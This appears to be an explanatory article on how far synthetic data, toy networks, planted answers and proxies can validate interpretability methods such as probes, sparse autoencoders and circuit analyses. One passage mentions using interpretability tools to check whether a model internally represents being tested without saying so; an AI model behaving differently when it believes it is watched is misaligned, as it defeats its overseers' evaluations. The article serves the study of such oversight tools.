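# Evaluating interpretability claims with small controlled studies: what synthetic data and proxies can and cannot establish

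## What small controlled studies of interpretability are

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. This research is needed because nobody sets a network's millions or billions of numerical weights by hand. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training sets the weights. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Much of the current work is called mechanistic interpretability. It aims to describe the internal steps that produce a behaviour, in the hope of predicting, monitoring or correcting the models that people use.

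A small controlled study tests whether an interpretability method works by applying it to something small enough to build or to check, such as a made-up dataset, a network of a few neurons, or a narrow task whose answer an experiment can settle. Researchers use these studies because nobody can say whether a method's output is right on a large language model. According to *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), nearly all work on new designs of sparse autoencoder (a tool explained below) includes experiments on synthetic models.

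### The basic terms in one small network

Take an invented network that receives a picture of one coloured shape and outputs "yes" if the shape is a red triangle. Between input and output sits one layer of three neurons, *a*, *b* and *c*. For four pictures the neurons take these values:

| Picture | *a* | *b* | *c* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
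| Blue triangle | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red triangle | 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |

The output step adds *a* and *c* and gives "yes" when the sum exceeds 1.5.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. For the red circle, it is (1, 1, 0). In a language model, the list usually has hundreds or thousands of numbers.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as redness. Making a shape red adds (1, 1, 0) to its activation and making it a triangle adds (0, 1, 1), so each feature here is a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues regard the general claim that features are directions as a useful approximation that works only in some settings.

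A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from the activations. It is usually a logistic regression, which finds a weighted sum of the activations and a cut-off. For redness, a probe that uses only *a*, with a cut-off of 0.5, classifies all four pictures correctly.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. Ideally, the dictionary for these pictures would contain (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and the SAE would write the red triangle's activation as their sum.

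A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. In this network, the circuit for spotting red triangles consists of *a*, *c* and the output step, but not neuron *b*.

An *intervention* changes an internal value, by deleting it or replacing it with its value on another input, to see how this affects the output. On the red triangle, setting *a* to zero lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and flips the output to "no", while setting *b* to zero changes nothing.

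### Why there is no answer key

*Ground truth* is the correct answer against which a researcher scores a method's output. We know it for the network above because the table and the output rule fully describe that network. Nobody has the list of true features for a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso name this as a key obstacle to improving SAEs.

"Ground truth" also has another use, which can hide the problem. In *Represented but misread* (2026), it means the state of the world, such as whether an AI wrote a text or whether a statement is true. Researchers often have labels for this and can use them to check a probe on every example. But the labels describe the input, while the claim is usually about the network. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "red triangle" and training gives it the weights (1, 2, 1). The weighted sum is 6 for the red triangle, 3 for the red circle and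 the blue triangle, and 0 for the blue circle, so a cut-off of 4.5 gives a perfect score. The layer holds only "red" and "triangle", as separate directions, and the probe adds them up, but the researcher could easily report a "red triangle" feature in the layer. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) warns of this case.

An SAE can go wrong in the same place. If its dictionary has a third direction, (1, 2, 1), it can still rebuild all four activations exactly, but with one direction for the red triangle instead of two. A common sparsity penalty adds up the coefficients on directions of length one. For the red triangle, this penalty is 2√2 (about 2.83) with the pair and √6 (about 2.45) with the single direction, so the training objective favours the single direction. Both scores that the researcher can see, reconstruction and sparsity, are therefore at least as good for the dictionary that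 misdescribes the layer.

Circuits raise a similar difficulty. The rule "yes when *b* exceeds 1.5" gives the right output on every picture in the table, but the network does not follow that rule. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting to show that matching outputs do not establish a matching mechanism, since many different algorithms put a list in order. Interventions can help. In this network, deleting *b* has no effect, which rules out the *b* explanation. But interventions are not always conclusive. Suppose the output step gave "yes" if either *a* plus *c* or *b* alone exceeded 1.5. Deleting any one neuron on the red triangle would then leave the output at "yes", and a researcher who tested the neurons one by one would conclude that none of them matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several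 pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour. It treats overdetermination as one of the main reasons why explanations of networks are often not *identifiable*, meaning that the available observations do not single out one explanation from its rivals.

A plausible explanation of a language model cannot simply be marked right or wrong, because it may be one of several that fit. It may also depend partly on the describer's choices. Barez and colleagues point out that the same circuit can be described at different levels of abstraction, and they leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view and values an explanation for the prediction and control it makes possible. On that view the question of ground truth matters less, but it still matters, because someone has to decide which predictions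 count and test them.

In a forum post called *The Ground Truth Problem*, the interpretability researcher Jessica Rumbelow explained why interpretations are hard to check. A model's architecture and weights determine exactly what it does, so in one sense the ground truth is available, but no human can read it. Anyone can read a sentence like "this model classifies cats", but it is imprecise. A useful interpretation presumably lies somewhere between the two. One method might report that a cat classifier relies on ears and whiskers, while another reports that it relies on eyes and tails. Both reports are easy to understand. Sanity checks can rule out a method that is obviously broken, but they can't show which of two methods that pass is right. Researchers also commonly judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible to them, which Rumbelow thought was a terrible idea.

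She suggested testing methods on a model that people understand completely. The simplest such model is a function that adds up its inputs. A saliency method, which scores how much each input contributed to the output, is applied to this function to explain the total. For inputs 3, 5 and 2, the correct scores are 3, 5 and 2, so researchers can see whether the method is wrong and on which inputs.

One commenter granted that toy settings supply a ground truth, but replied that nobody then knows how well the tools carry over to real structures, which are certainly more complex and may be complex in a different way. The same commenter asked what a ground truth would look like outside toy settings. Researchers can check an explanation of a network that does modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) because they have the exact mathematics. They have no comparably exact account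 of what a car is, so they can't check in the same way the claim that some pattern of numbers represents cars. Another commenter doubted that there was a single answer to find, since many different sets of conditions can make a classifier give the right result. On that view, the ears-and-whiskers explanation is useful because it points to failures, such as an animal that has cat's ears but is not a cat.

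A weaker version of Rumbelow's proposal survives these objections. Testing an interpretability method on a model that computes a sum takes very little effort, and a failure is serious reason to doubt the method, but passing is very little evidence that it can explain a model that recognizes cats.

### Planted answers and proxies

Researchers work around the lack of known correct answers in two ways. One is to use a *planted answer*, which is ground truth that the experimenter builds into the data or the network. In *SynthSAEBench*, for example, the *generator* (the program and settings that produce the synthetic dataset) fixes 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space as the features. For each sample, it randomly sets which features are present and how strongly, adds up their directions, and outputs the sum as an artificial activation. The SAE under test receives only these sums. The researcher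 then compares the directions the SAE has learned with the planted ones and counts how many it found.

The other way is to keep the real model and change what one measures. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity or a constructed object that stands in for something nobody can observe. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) starts from the system cards that the developer Anthropic publishes with its models. In them, Anthropic uses interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether a model represents that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention it. These questions have no known answers to check the tools against. The paper therefore proposes similar questions that an experiment can answer, which ask what in the prompt caused a model's odd response. To check an explanation, one changes the prompt and runs the model again. The paper concedes that anyone who can do this doesn't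 need the tool, and that the score matters only for what it suggests about the harder questions.

Constructed objects can be proxies too. A researcher who studies an SAE's dictionary instead of the activations it was meant to rewrite is using the dictionary as a stand-in for the network. Barez and colleagues use the term "proxy fidelity problem" for the worry that the stand-in may contain features and circuits that the original lacks. Planted answers and proxies therefore have different limitations. Planting an answer gives the researcher a known truth about an object of no interest in itself, while a proxy lets the researcher study the right object, or one close to it, by measuring something other than the property of interest.

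The main advantage of a small controlled study is that the right answer is known. Researchers can therefore score a method instead of judging whether its results look plausible, and they can see how it fails as well as how often. Small studies are also quick to repeat. Training one SAE on the standard *SynthSAEBench* data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a researcher can run the same comparison with several *seeds* (the numbers that fix the random choices of a run) and see how much of a difference is due to chance. Researchers can also change one factor at a time. For example, a synthetic data generator has separate settings for whether related concepts occur together and whether specific concepts fall under general ones, neither of which can be switched off in real text. If an SAE recovers the planted features when they occur independently but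 loses them when they are correlated, with all else fixed, then the correlation caused the failure.

### Three sources of weakness

The most visible weakness of small controlled studies is the size of their synthetic datasets. A handful of cases can't rule out rival explanations, as the four pictures above showed. A larger dataset still contains only what the designer of its generator thought to include. The features in *SynthSAEBench* are directions by construction, so its results can't be evidence about whether a language model's features are directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore offer the benchmark as a lower bound, since an SAE design that fails where its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work elsewhere.

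Proxies are weak wherever the quantity measured differs from the quantity in the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch as one of four ways an interpretability result can fail. In its example, a researcher shows that a simple probe can read a concept off a network's activations, then reports that the network computes that concept. The prompt-changing test is limited by how much the causes that a changed prompt can reveal overlap with the causes that people want interpretability tools to find.

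Settings chosen by exploration are harder to detect from outside, because the finished result doesn't show how they were chosen. Researchers pick a layer, a dictionary size, a strength for the sparsity penalty, a metric and a set of examples, often after seeing which ones work. Barez and colleagues criticize results on carefully selected examples, and methods that depend on many such choices. Planting a known answer doesn't prevent this problem and can make it worse, because researchers can easily keep adjusting the settings until the method finds that answer, which they couldn't do on a language model where the answer is unknown.

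## Stating the claim and what the study could show

A team that writes its claim down before running an experiment can't quietly change it afterwards to fit whichever setting worked. It can also check whether the planned study could support the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to declare three things: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what forms of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. They can state these in ordinary words. A team can still choose all three to favour its preferred explanation, but readers who see the choices can treat them as assumptions. The paper exempts exploratory work, which produces hypotheses instead of testing them. A team can therefore explore first, write down the claim, and then test it on data it didn't use while exploring.

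### An invented example

This example uses a hypothetical team and hypothetical numbers. The team says that its method finds the direction for "the speaker is uncertain" in a language model, and it has two results.

The first compares the method's direction with a proxy. The team averages the model's activations over sentences with unsure speakers and subtracts the average over sentences with confident ones, which gives a *difference-of-means* direction. The cosine between the method's direction and this proxy is 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

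The second result comes from *steering*, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it works on a prompt. The team wrote 100 yes/no items from 10 templates. One item is "Ana says the shop shuts at six. Is Ana sure?" If the direction carries uncertainty, steering along it should produce "no" on this item and "yes" on items that ask whether Ana is in doubt. Each prediction applies to half the items, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50. The team tried 50 combinations of layer and steering strength, and the best one produced the predicted answer on 61 items.

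"We found the model's uncertainty direction" is too vague to test. A testable version would be: "In this model, at this layer and strength, adding our direction produces the predicted answer more often than adding a random direction of the same length, on items from templates we did not use to choose the settings." This version specifies the model, the intervention, the comparison and the kind of item, so the team can say beforehand which scores would count against it. The team can't confirm this claim with its score of 61 on the 100 items, because it used those items to pick the settings.

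### Five claims of rising strength

| Claim | Example wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The method can work in some case | "It found the right direction at least once" | One case with a known answer, and a score that luck would rarely produce |
| It recovers planted structure under a stated generator | "On data from generator G, it finds 80% of the planted directions on average" | Many datasets from G, several seeds, and a fixed definition of "finds" |
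| It beats a rival there | "On data from G, it finds more of them than method R" | Both methods on the same datasets with equal tuning effort, and the spread of the difference |
| A given network uses this mechanism | "This model uses this direction to answer questions about doubt" | Interventions in that network for which rival accounts predict different results |
| Large models in general use it | "Large language models use such a direction" | A sample of models, and a stated respect in which they are alike |

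The first three claims are about a method and the last two are about networks, so no amount of success with planted answers can show what a particular language model does. A team can also show that a network uses a mechanism without running a synthetic test.

Researchers have to name the generator when they make a claim about planted structure. Otherwise, "finds 80% of features" sounds like a fixed property of the method, even though the figure could change if features occurred together more or less often.

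Comparisons between methods depend on how much each one was tuned or improved. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran five SAE designs on their synthetic benchmark, with five seeds per sparsity level. They also adjusted some training settings of one design, JumpReLU, to suit the synthetic data, and gave another, Matryoshka, an improved version of an extra training objective. Matryoshka recovered features best and stayed ahead in most variations of the data. The researchers report these adjustments openly, but measuring how much of a lead comes from the design itself would require tuning and improving every design with equal care.

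Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several things that researchers often conflate when they claim that a network uses a mechanism. A network can contain information without using it, and a component can affect behaviour without doing the job the researcher has in mind. In their example of the second problem, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain impairs its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream. Deleting part of a neural network can mislead researchers in a similar way, and later parts can also compensate for the loss.

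Hu and colleagues recommend stating what the component is claimed to do and working out what else should be true if the claim is right. In the invented example, steering along a direction that carries the speaker's uncertainty should change answers about whether Ana is sure, but not answers about when the shop shuts. If it changes both, the direction may just disturb the model or make its answers less certain in general.

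The claim about large models in general needs a population and a sample, as in any survey. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be. What counts as "the same mechanism" in two models is also unclear. Trott lists five possible criteria: the components do the same thing, appear at the same stage of training, sit in similar places, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space.

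He tested two of these on a simple kind of attention head, a component that draws information from other positions in the text. The heads he studied look at the immediately preceding token (a word or piece of a word). He used four small Pythia language models, with 14 million to 410 million weights, and nine seeds of each. In all four sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied much more. A general claim about these heads in language models could therefore hold for when they appear but not for where they are. The test also measured only where the heads look, which Trott calls necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do.

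The mechanisms behind more complicated abilities may vary more between networks. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which studied how small models handle words with several meanings, suggests that different mechanisms can support the same ability even in networks with the same architecture and training data. Even a thorough account of one network may therefore not apply to others.

### Observational, interventional and counterfactual claims

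The evidence for a claim about a network also has to be of the right kind. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- An *observational* claim says that two things go together. "The speaker's uncertainty can be read from this layer" is one.
- An *interventional* claim says what happens, usually on average, when somebody changes something. "Adding this direction makes the model say 'no' more often when asked whether a speaker is sure" is one.
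- A *counterfactual* claim is about a particular case that has already happened. "On this prompt, the model would have said 'yes' if this activation had been different" is one.

Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, which is when a model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, refusal can be read from that layer. But some earlier property, such as rude wording, might cause both the activations and the refusals, in which case changing the activations would not affect refusals. If a researcher replaces the activations and refusals become more common, that rules out this explanation for the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the change would work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's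 refusals).

The cosine of 0.9 in the invented example is observational, because the team computed it without changing anything in the model. The steering score is interventional, but even a much better score would show only that the direction can be used to control the answers. Joshi and colleagues warn that such a direction can mix several concepts and can work through a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text and doesn't change unrelated answers would make the stronger reading more plausible.

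Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. With a neural network, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, which shows what that exact edit does to the output. But people usually want to know about a concept, such as whether the model would have answered "yes" if Ana had sounded sure. Editing the activation answers this only if the edit changes the speaker's uncertainty and nothing else, which is what the team is trying to show. Rewriting Ana's sentence avoids that problem but changes other words along with her confidence. With either method, the team has to say what it is holding fixed.

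In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They judged strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong. The verb in a claim should match the evidence. "Can be read from" suits a probe and "changes" suits an intervention, while "uses" and "represents" need more evidence than either provides.

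### The lower-bound argument

A synthetic test can't show what a language model does, but it may show that a method is unlikely to work on one. This is the sense in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer SynthSAEBench as a lower bound, or minimum requirement. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The synthetic data satisfy the assumptions on which the method rests.
2. In every other respect that matters to the method, they are no harder than a real model's activations.
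3. Success was possible.
4. The researchers trained the method well enough to show what it can do.
5. The method failed by a standard set beforehand.

If all five hold, the method will probably fail on a real model too.

SAEs are built on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions. This holds in SynthSAEBench, where only about 34 of the 16,384 planted directions are active at a time.

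The argument is weaker on whether the synthetic case is easier in every relevant respect. The benchmark has too many feature directions for them all to be at right angles in 768 dimensions, and the more they overlap, the harder they are to tell apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the overlap by averaging each feature's largest cosine with any other, which gives about 0.15. They calculate that even ten trillion random directions would stay below 0.1 in a space of 6,000 or more dimensions, the size found in large language models. The benchmark is therefore harder in this respect than a large model, and a method that fails only because of overlap might do better there.

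They chose the level of overlap to match their estimate for a billion features in Gemma-2-2b, a small language model with about 2,000 dimensions. They also repeated the test with other widths, up to 1,536. Overlap shrinks with the square root of the width, so doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 only reduces it to about 0.11. Real features might overlap more than random directions do, which would make the real case even harder, but nobody has the list of features needed to check.

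A real model could also have properties that help SAEs. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more from sample to sample, every SAE design learned directions that matched the planted ones more closely, but the SAEs became worse at detecting when a feature was present.

A method's failure counts against it only if the data contain enough information for some method to succeed. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves results about when networks trained with labels can recover the hidden variables behind their data. Recovery generally fails when the representation has fewer dimensions than there are variables. It can still be possible if few variables are active at once and no variable enters the data along a direction that is a weighted sum of a few others' directions.

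A similar condition suggests that SynthSAEBench is solvable in principle. If two different sets of 34 features could produce the same activation, a set of at most 68 planted directions would be linearly dependent. This essentially never happens with random directions in 768 dimensions. Someone who knew the directions and had unlimited computing time could therefore work out which features were active in a typical sample.

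Finding the directions in the first place is harder. Probes trained with the correct labels reach an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1. The probe results show that a simple classifier can read the information, but not that a method without labels could find it. Success by a comparable method is better evidence. In another synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one SAE design recovered the planted features almost perfectly under one of two conditions, so the task was possible without labels at least under that condition.

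The experimenter can also make success impossible. The SAEs recommended for SynthSAEBench have 4,096 directions for 16,384 features, too few for each feature to have its own, and the training objective rewards them for mixing features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend this choice by arguing that SAEs for language models are always too narrow as well. That is a good reason to study narrow SAEs, but the conclusion then applies only to them. Training an SAE with 16,384 directions on the same data would help show how much of the failure comes from having too few directions.

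Some failures are built into the method. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives what an SAE will learn under certain mathematical assumptions and finds that it does not, in general, recover the true features. Some come out too weak and others vanish. In one example, the second feature is the strongest, with a true value of 1.0, but the first is strongest in the SAE's output, at 0.5. Where a result like this applies, the method was certain to fail before the study was run, but the failure still counts against it.

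Inadequate training can lower a design's score, and a researcher who doesn't check for it may blame the design. In SynthSAEBench, two of the SAE designs had many directions that were almost never active, especially when the experimenters allowed few active directions per sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training had settled into a poor solution. Their improved objective for Matryoshka SAEs reduced the problem and raised the scores, so some of the original failure came from the training.

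An F1 of 0.88 falls short of perfect recovery, but it may be good enough for someone who wants a rough search tool. Unless researchers set a standard in advance, almost any score between chance and 1 can be called either a success or a failure.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption that features are directions. Their results support only part of this conclusion. SAEs struggle even when the assumption is true, so a false assumption can't fully explain why they fail on language models. But the assumption could still be false for language models and make SAEs perform worse on them.

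### Why success proves less

A method that passes a minimum requirement may still fail the others. The test checks whether the method works when its assumptions are true, and those assumptions may not hold in a real model. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) raises this problem with Tracr, which turns a readable program into a working transformer (the type of network behind current language models). What researchers find in such a network may not generalise to one that learned from data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) cautions that an SAE that recovers synthetic features better may not be easier to interpret or more useful on language.

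Failing a synthetic test can be much stronger evidence than passing one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20% of new methods would work on a real model, and that the synthetic test passes 95% of those and 50% of the methods that wouldn't work. A method that fails the test then has about a 2% chance of working on the real model. A method that passes has a 32% chance, up from 20%, but it still probably won't work.

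How much a failure counts against a method depends on the assumptions. If the synthetic data are too hard or the training is poor, perhaps only 60% of good methods would pass. A failure then lowers the chance that the method is good from 20% to about 17%, which is little reason to abandon it.

### Four ways a result can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failure modes, and a simplified version of its formula helps to keep them apart. For an explanation *e*, let

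L(*e*) = the average, over the chosen questions *q*, of the error between the network's answer to *q* and the answer that *e* predicts.

A question might be "what does the network output on this prompt?" or "what does it output if we delete this component?" The researcher chooses a form of explanation, such as single directions or circuits, and looks for the explanation of that form with the lowest L.

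*Estimation error* means that the measured L, or the explanation chosen from it, differs from what unlimited data would give. The causes include too few examples, chance variation between seeds, and failure to correct for trying many options. All of them could have affected the score of 61. The best of 50 settings will usually score above 50 even if none of them works. Items from the same template are also likely to go right or wrong together, so 100 items may provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent ones. Using fresh items, more templates and settings fixed beforehand would help.

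*Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen form has a high L. For example, the model might represent a speaker's hesitation, a lack of evidence and a polite "perhaps" in three separate ways. No single direction would then describe its handling of uncertainty well, even if the team had a better method for finding one. A team can suspect misspecification when the error stays high however much data it collects and however well it searches. It can then allow a richer form of explanation, such as several directions.

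*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations share the lowest L. In the paper's small example, the input is either 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Deleting either component alone leaves the output correct for both inputs, so "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all have an error of zero. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both do it", which is the true one, and leaves the other two tied. Testing more inputs can't help because there are only two.

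Intervening on A and B separately can distinguish these explanations. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation "B does it" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 refutes "A does it" in the same way, leaving only "both". The right interventions are easy to find in this tiny network, but the paper acknowledges that finding them in large networks is an unsolved problem.

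The invented team's cosine score has a similar problem. Two directions can each have a cosine of 0.9 with the proxy but a cosine of only 0.62 with each other. Both would get the same score, so the score gives no reason to call either one *the* uncertainty direction. SAEs have this problem on a larger scale. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier findings that two SAEs trained on the same data need not learn the same dictionary.

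Estimation error and non-identifiability can both make the answer change from one seed to the next, but more data of the same kind distinguishes them. If the answers start to converge, the problem was estimation error. If they still differ and score equally well, the problem is non-identifiability, meaning the data don't determine a single answer. The paper then recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

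The fourth failure is a *mismatch between the quantity and the claim*. L can be low, precisely measured and lowest for a single explanation, while its questions aren't the ones the claim is about. The team's cosine measures agreement with a difference of means, and that difference includes everything that separates the two sets of sentences. If the unsure speakers use longer sentences or say "maybe" more often, the proxy will partly point towards length or that word, and a method that finds the same mixture will score well. Repeating the study with more seeds would only make the 0.9 more precise. A null model, such as the same network with random weights, can reveal some mismatches. If the method scores about as well on the null model, its score can't be evidence of anything the original model learned. Other mismatches can be found only by checking whether the stated claim and the description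 of what the team measured are about the same thing.

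## Choosing a test case with a known answer

Researchers can plant a known answer in anything from a set of random numbers to a language model with 70 billion weights. The answer is usually more complete in artificial cases. A researcher who generates synthetic activations knows every feature in them, but one who plants a behaviour in a language model knows one thing the model does and very little else. More natural cases give better reason to expect a result to carry over to the models people use.

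### Synthetic activations

A synthetic dataset of activations involves no network at all, only lists of numbers from a generator. Earlier tests of this kind often had fewer than ten independent features, and researchers tended to build a new one for each paper, which made results hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench as a larger, standard version. Its generator works in six steps:

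1. It gives each feature *i* a direction **d**ᵢ of length one, by drawing 768 random numbers from a normal distribution and dividing them by the length of the resulting vector. It then pushes the directions apart for 100 steps of gradient descent, to reduce chance overlaps.
2. It gives each feature a firing probability *p*ᵢ, which is the share of samples that should contain the feature. The probabilities fall roughly as 1/√*i*, from 0.4 for the commonest feature to 0.0005 for the rarest.
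3. For each sample, it draws a normally distributed number *g*ᵢ for every feature. The feature fires if *g*ᵢ exceeds a threshold, which the generator sets so that this happens with probability *p*ᵢ. When the numbers for two features are correlated, the features tend to fire together, but each keeps its own overall probability.
4. It gives each firing feature a strength *c*ᵢ = max(0, *μ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢ*ε*), where *ε* is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution. The average strengths *μ*ᵢ run from 5 down to 4.
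5. It applies a hierarchy. A feature's strength drops to zero if its parent is absent, so "golden retriever" cannot appear without "dog". If several children of one parent fire, the generator keeps one of them at random. It then scales the child's strength up or down with the parent's.
6. It adds everything up. The activation is **a** = *c*₁**d**₁ + *c*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**, where **b** is a small constant vector.

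The standard settings have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, each with three levels below its root and four children per parent. The random correlations from step 3 are weak. With the published settings, about 95% of pairs of *g* values should have a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1, so most of the dependence between features comes from the hierarchy.

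A small example has three features in two dimensions. "Animal" has direction (1, 0) and should appear in 40% of samples, "dog" has direction (0, 1) and should appear in 20%, and "red" has direction (0.6, 0.8) and should appear in 10%. The thresholds for "animal" and "red" are 0.25 and 1.28. "Dog" is a child of "animal", so the generator keeps it only in the 40% of samples that contain an animal. To reach 20% overall, the generator has to draw "dog" half the time, which puts its threshold at 0. The example omits the constant vector and the scaling of a child's strength.

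| Sample | *g* for animal, dog, red | Above threshold | After the hierarchy | Strengths | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.3, −0.4 | animal, dog | animal, dog | 3, 4 | (3, 4) |
| B | −0.5, 0.8, 1.6 | dog, red | red | 5 | (3, 4) |
| C | 0.6, −0.7, 1.5 | animal, red | animal, red | 3, 5 | (6, 4) |

Samples A and B contain different features but have the same activation. The generator's records distinguish them, but no method given only the activation could. The feature directions in this example are too close together for a fair test. Each feature's largest cosine with any other averages 0.73, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, where two small sets of features essentially never produce the same activation. A researcher who draws a toy dataset on paper should check for such collisions before attributing errors to the method.

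In the same example, if the *g* values for "animal" and "red" have a correlation of 0.5, the two features fire together in about 7.6% of samples instead of 4%, so about three in four red things are animals. An SAE might then learn a mixture of the two directions, which the researcher can detect by comparing the learned directions with the true ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of their activations to one layer of a small language model, Pythia-160m. They had no such measurement for the number of features, the strength of the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy, and they acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. A researcher can partly make up for this by varying the settings and checking whether the conclusion still holds. This is quick because the generator produces about 300,000 samples a second at the standard size,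 though it slows to about 7,000 with a million features.

Researchers can use synthetic activations to test how well a method recovers features from data produced by a specified generator, and whether it outperforms another method on that data. Synthetic activations can't support any claim about circuits, because nothing is computed from them and so an intervention has no output to change.

### Networks with weights set by hand

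The simplest way to get a network whose computation is known is to choose its weights directly. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this to test saliency methods, also called feature attribution methods. Its tests are modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Each test for tabular data pairs a synthetic dataset with a small handmade network that has one kind of behaviour. One network computes a weighted sum, much as Rumbelow proposed. In another, some inputs cancel the effect of others, as when a patient's normal temperature means little because they have just taken a drug for fever. Others compute a logical AND or OR.

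Knowing everything about a network doesn't always determine which attribution scores are correct. Lee and colleagues derive the correct scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and measuring how the output changes. This is uncontroversial for a weighted sum, but if either of two inputs would have been enough to produce the output, somebody has to decide how to divide the credit between them. For arbitrary logical formulas, the benchmark has no correct scores and uses a different kind of measure.

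Handmade networks are useful for exposing faults in software. One test includes inputs that raise the score of every class equally, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. DeepLIFT, a popular method, had an average error of 62.9 on this test as implemented in the Captum software library. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place, and moving the step reduced the error to zero. On networks trained for the same task, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, so anyone who tested it only on trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

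But a handmade network can also be harder than a trained one. On the test with cancelling inputs, three gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175 on the handmade networks and between 0.06 and 0.11 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that their handmade design drives the gradients to zero, while training spreads the cancellation over many neurons. The lower-bound argument assumes that the artificial case is no harder than the real one, and building a network by hand doesn't guarantee this.

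Setting the weights of a transformer by hand would be laborious. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automates this with a compiler. The researcher writes a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do, and Tracr converts it into weights. To reverse a string, for example, the program pairs each position with its mirror image and copies the token found there. Tracr turns the pairing rule into an attention pattern. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains that Tracr converts functions with a finite list of possible inputs into lookup tables and approximates continuous functions. Researchers can also use existing programs from TracrBench, a collection that includes 121 generated by GPT-4.

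With a compiled transformer, the researcher knows the algorithm and which component carries out each step. But the network looks very little like a trained one. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of its weights and activations are zero and that none of its features share dimensions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the compiler Tracr often uses more layers than the program needs, which also makes the network unusually wide. A method for finding circuits could do well on a compiled transformer just by ignoring whatever is zero, which would fail on a trained network. Compiled transformers are therefore best for checking that a method's code works and for catching gross failures, but poor for tuning a method or choosing between two that both do well.

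### Networks trained to follow a chosen circuit

InterpBench tries to keep Tracr's known answer but avoid its odd weights. Gupta and colleagues start with a transformer whose circuit they know, usually one compiled by Tracr. They then train a second transformer by gradient descent to carry out the same steps in components chosen in advance. They call this strict interchange intervention training.

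An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the base, but replaces the value of one component with the value it takes on the source. If the component carries the information that the circuit says it does, the output should change in the way the circuit predicts. Training repeats three steps for many pairs of inputs:

- *Swap a component in the circuit.* The procedure makes the same swap in the compiled transformer and in the matching part of the new one. The loss penalises any difference between their outputs.
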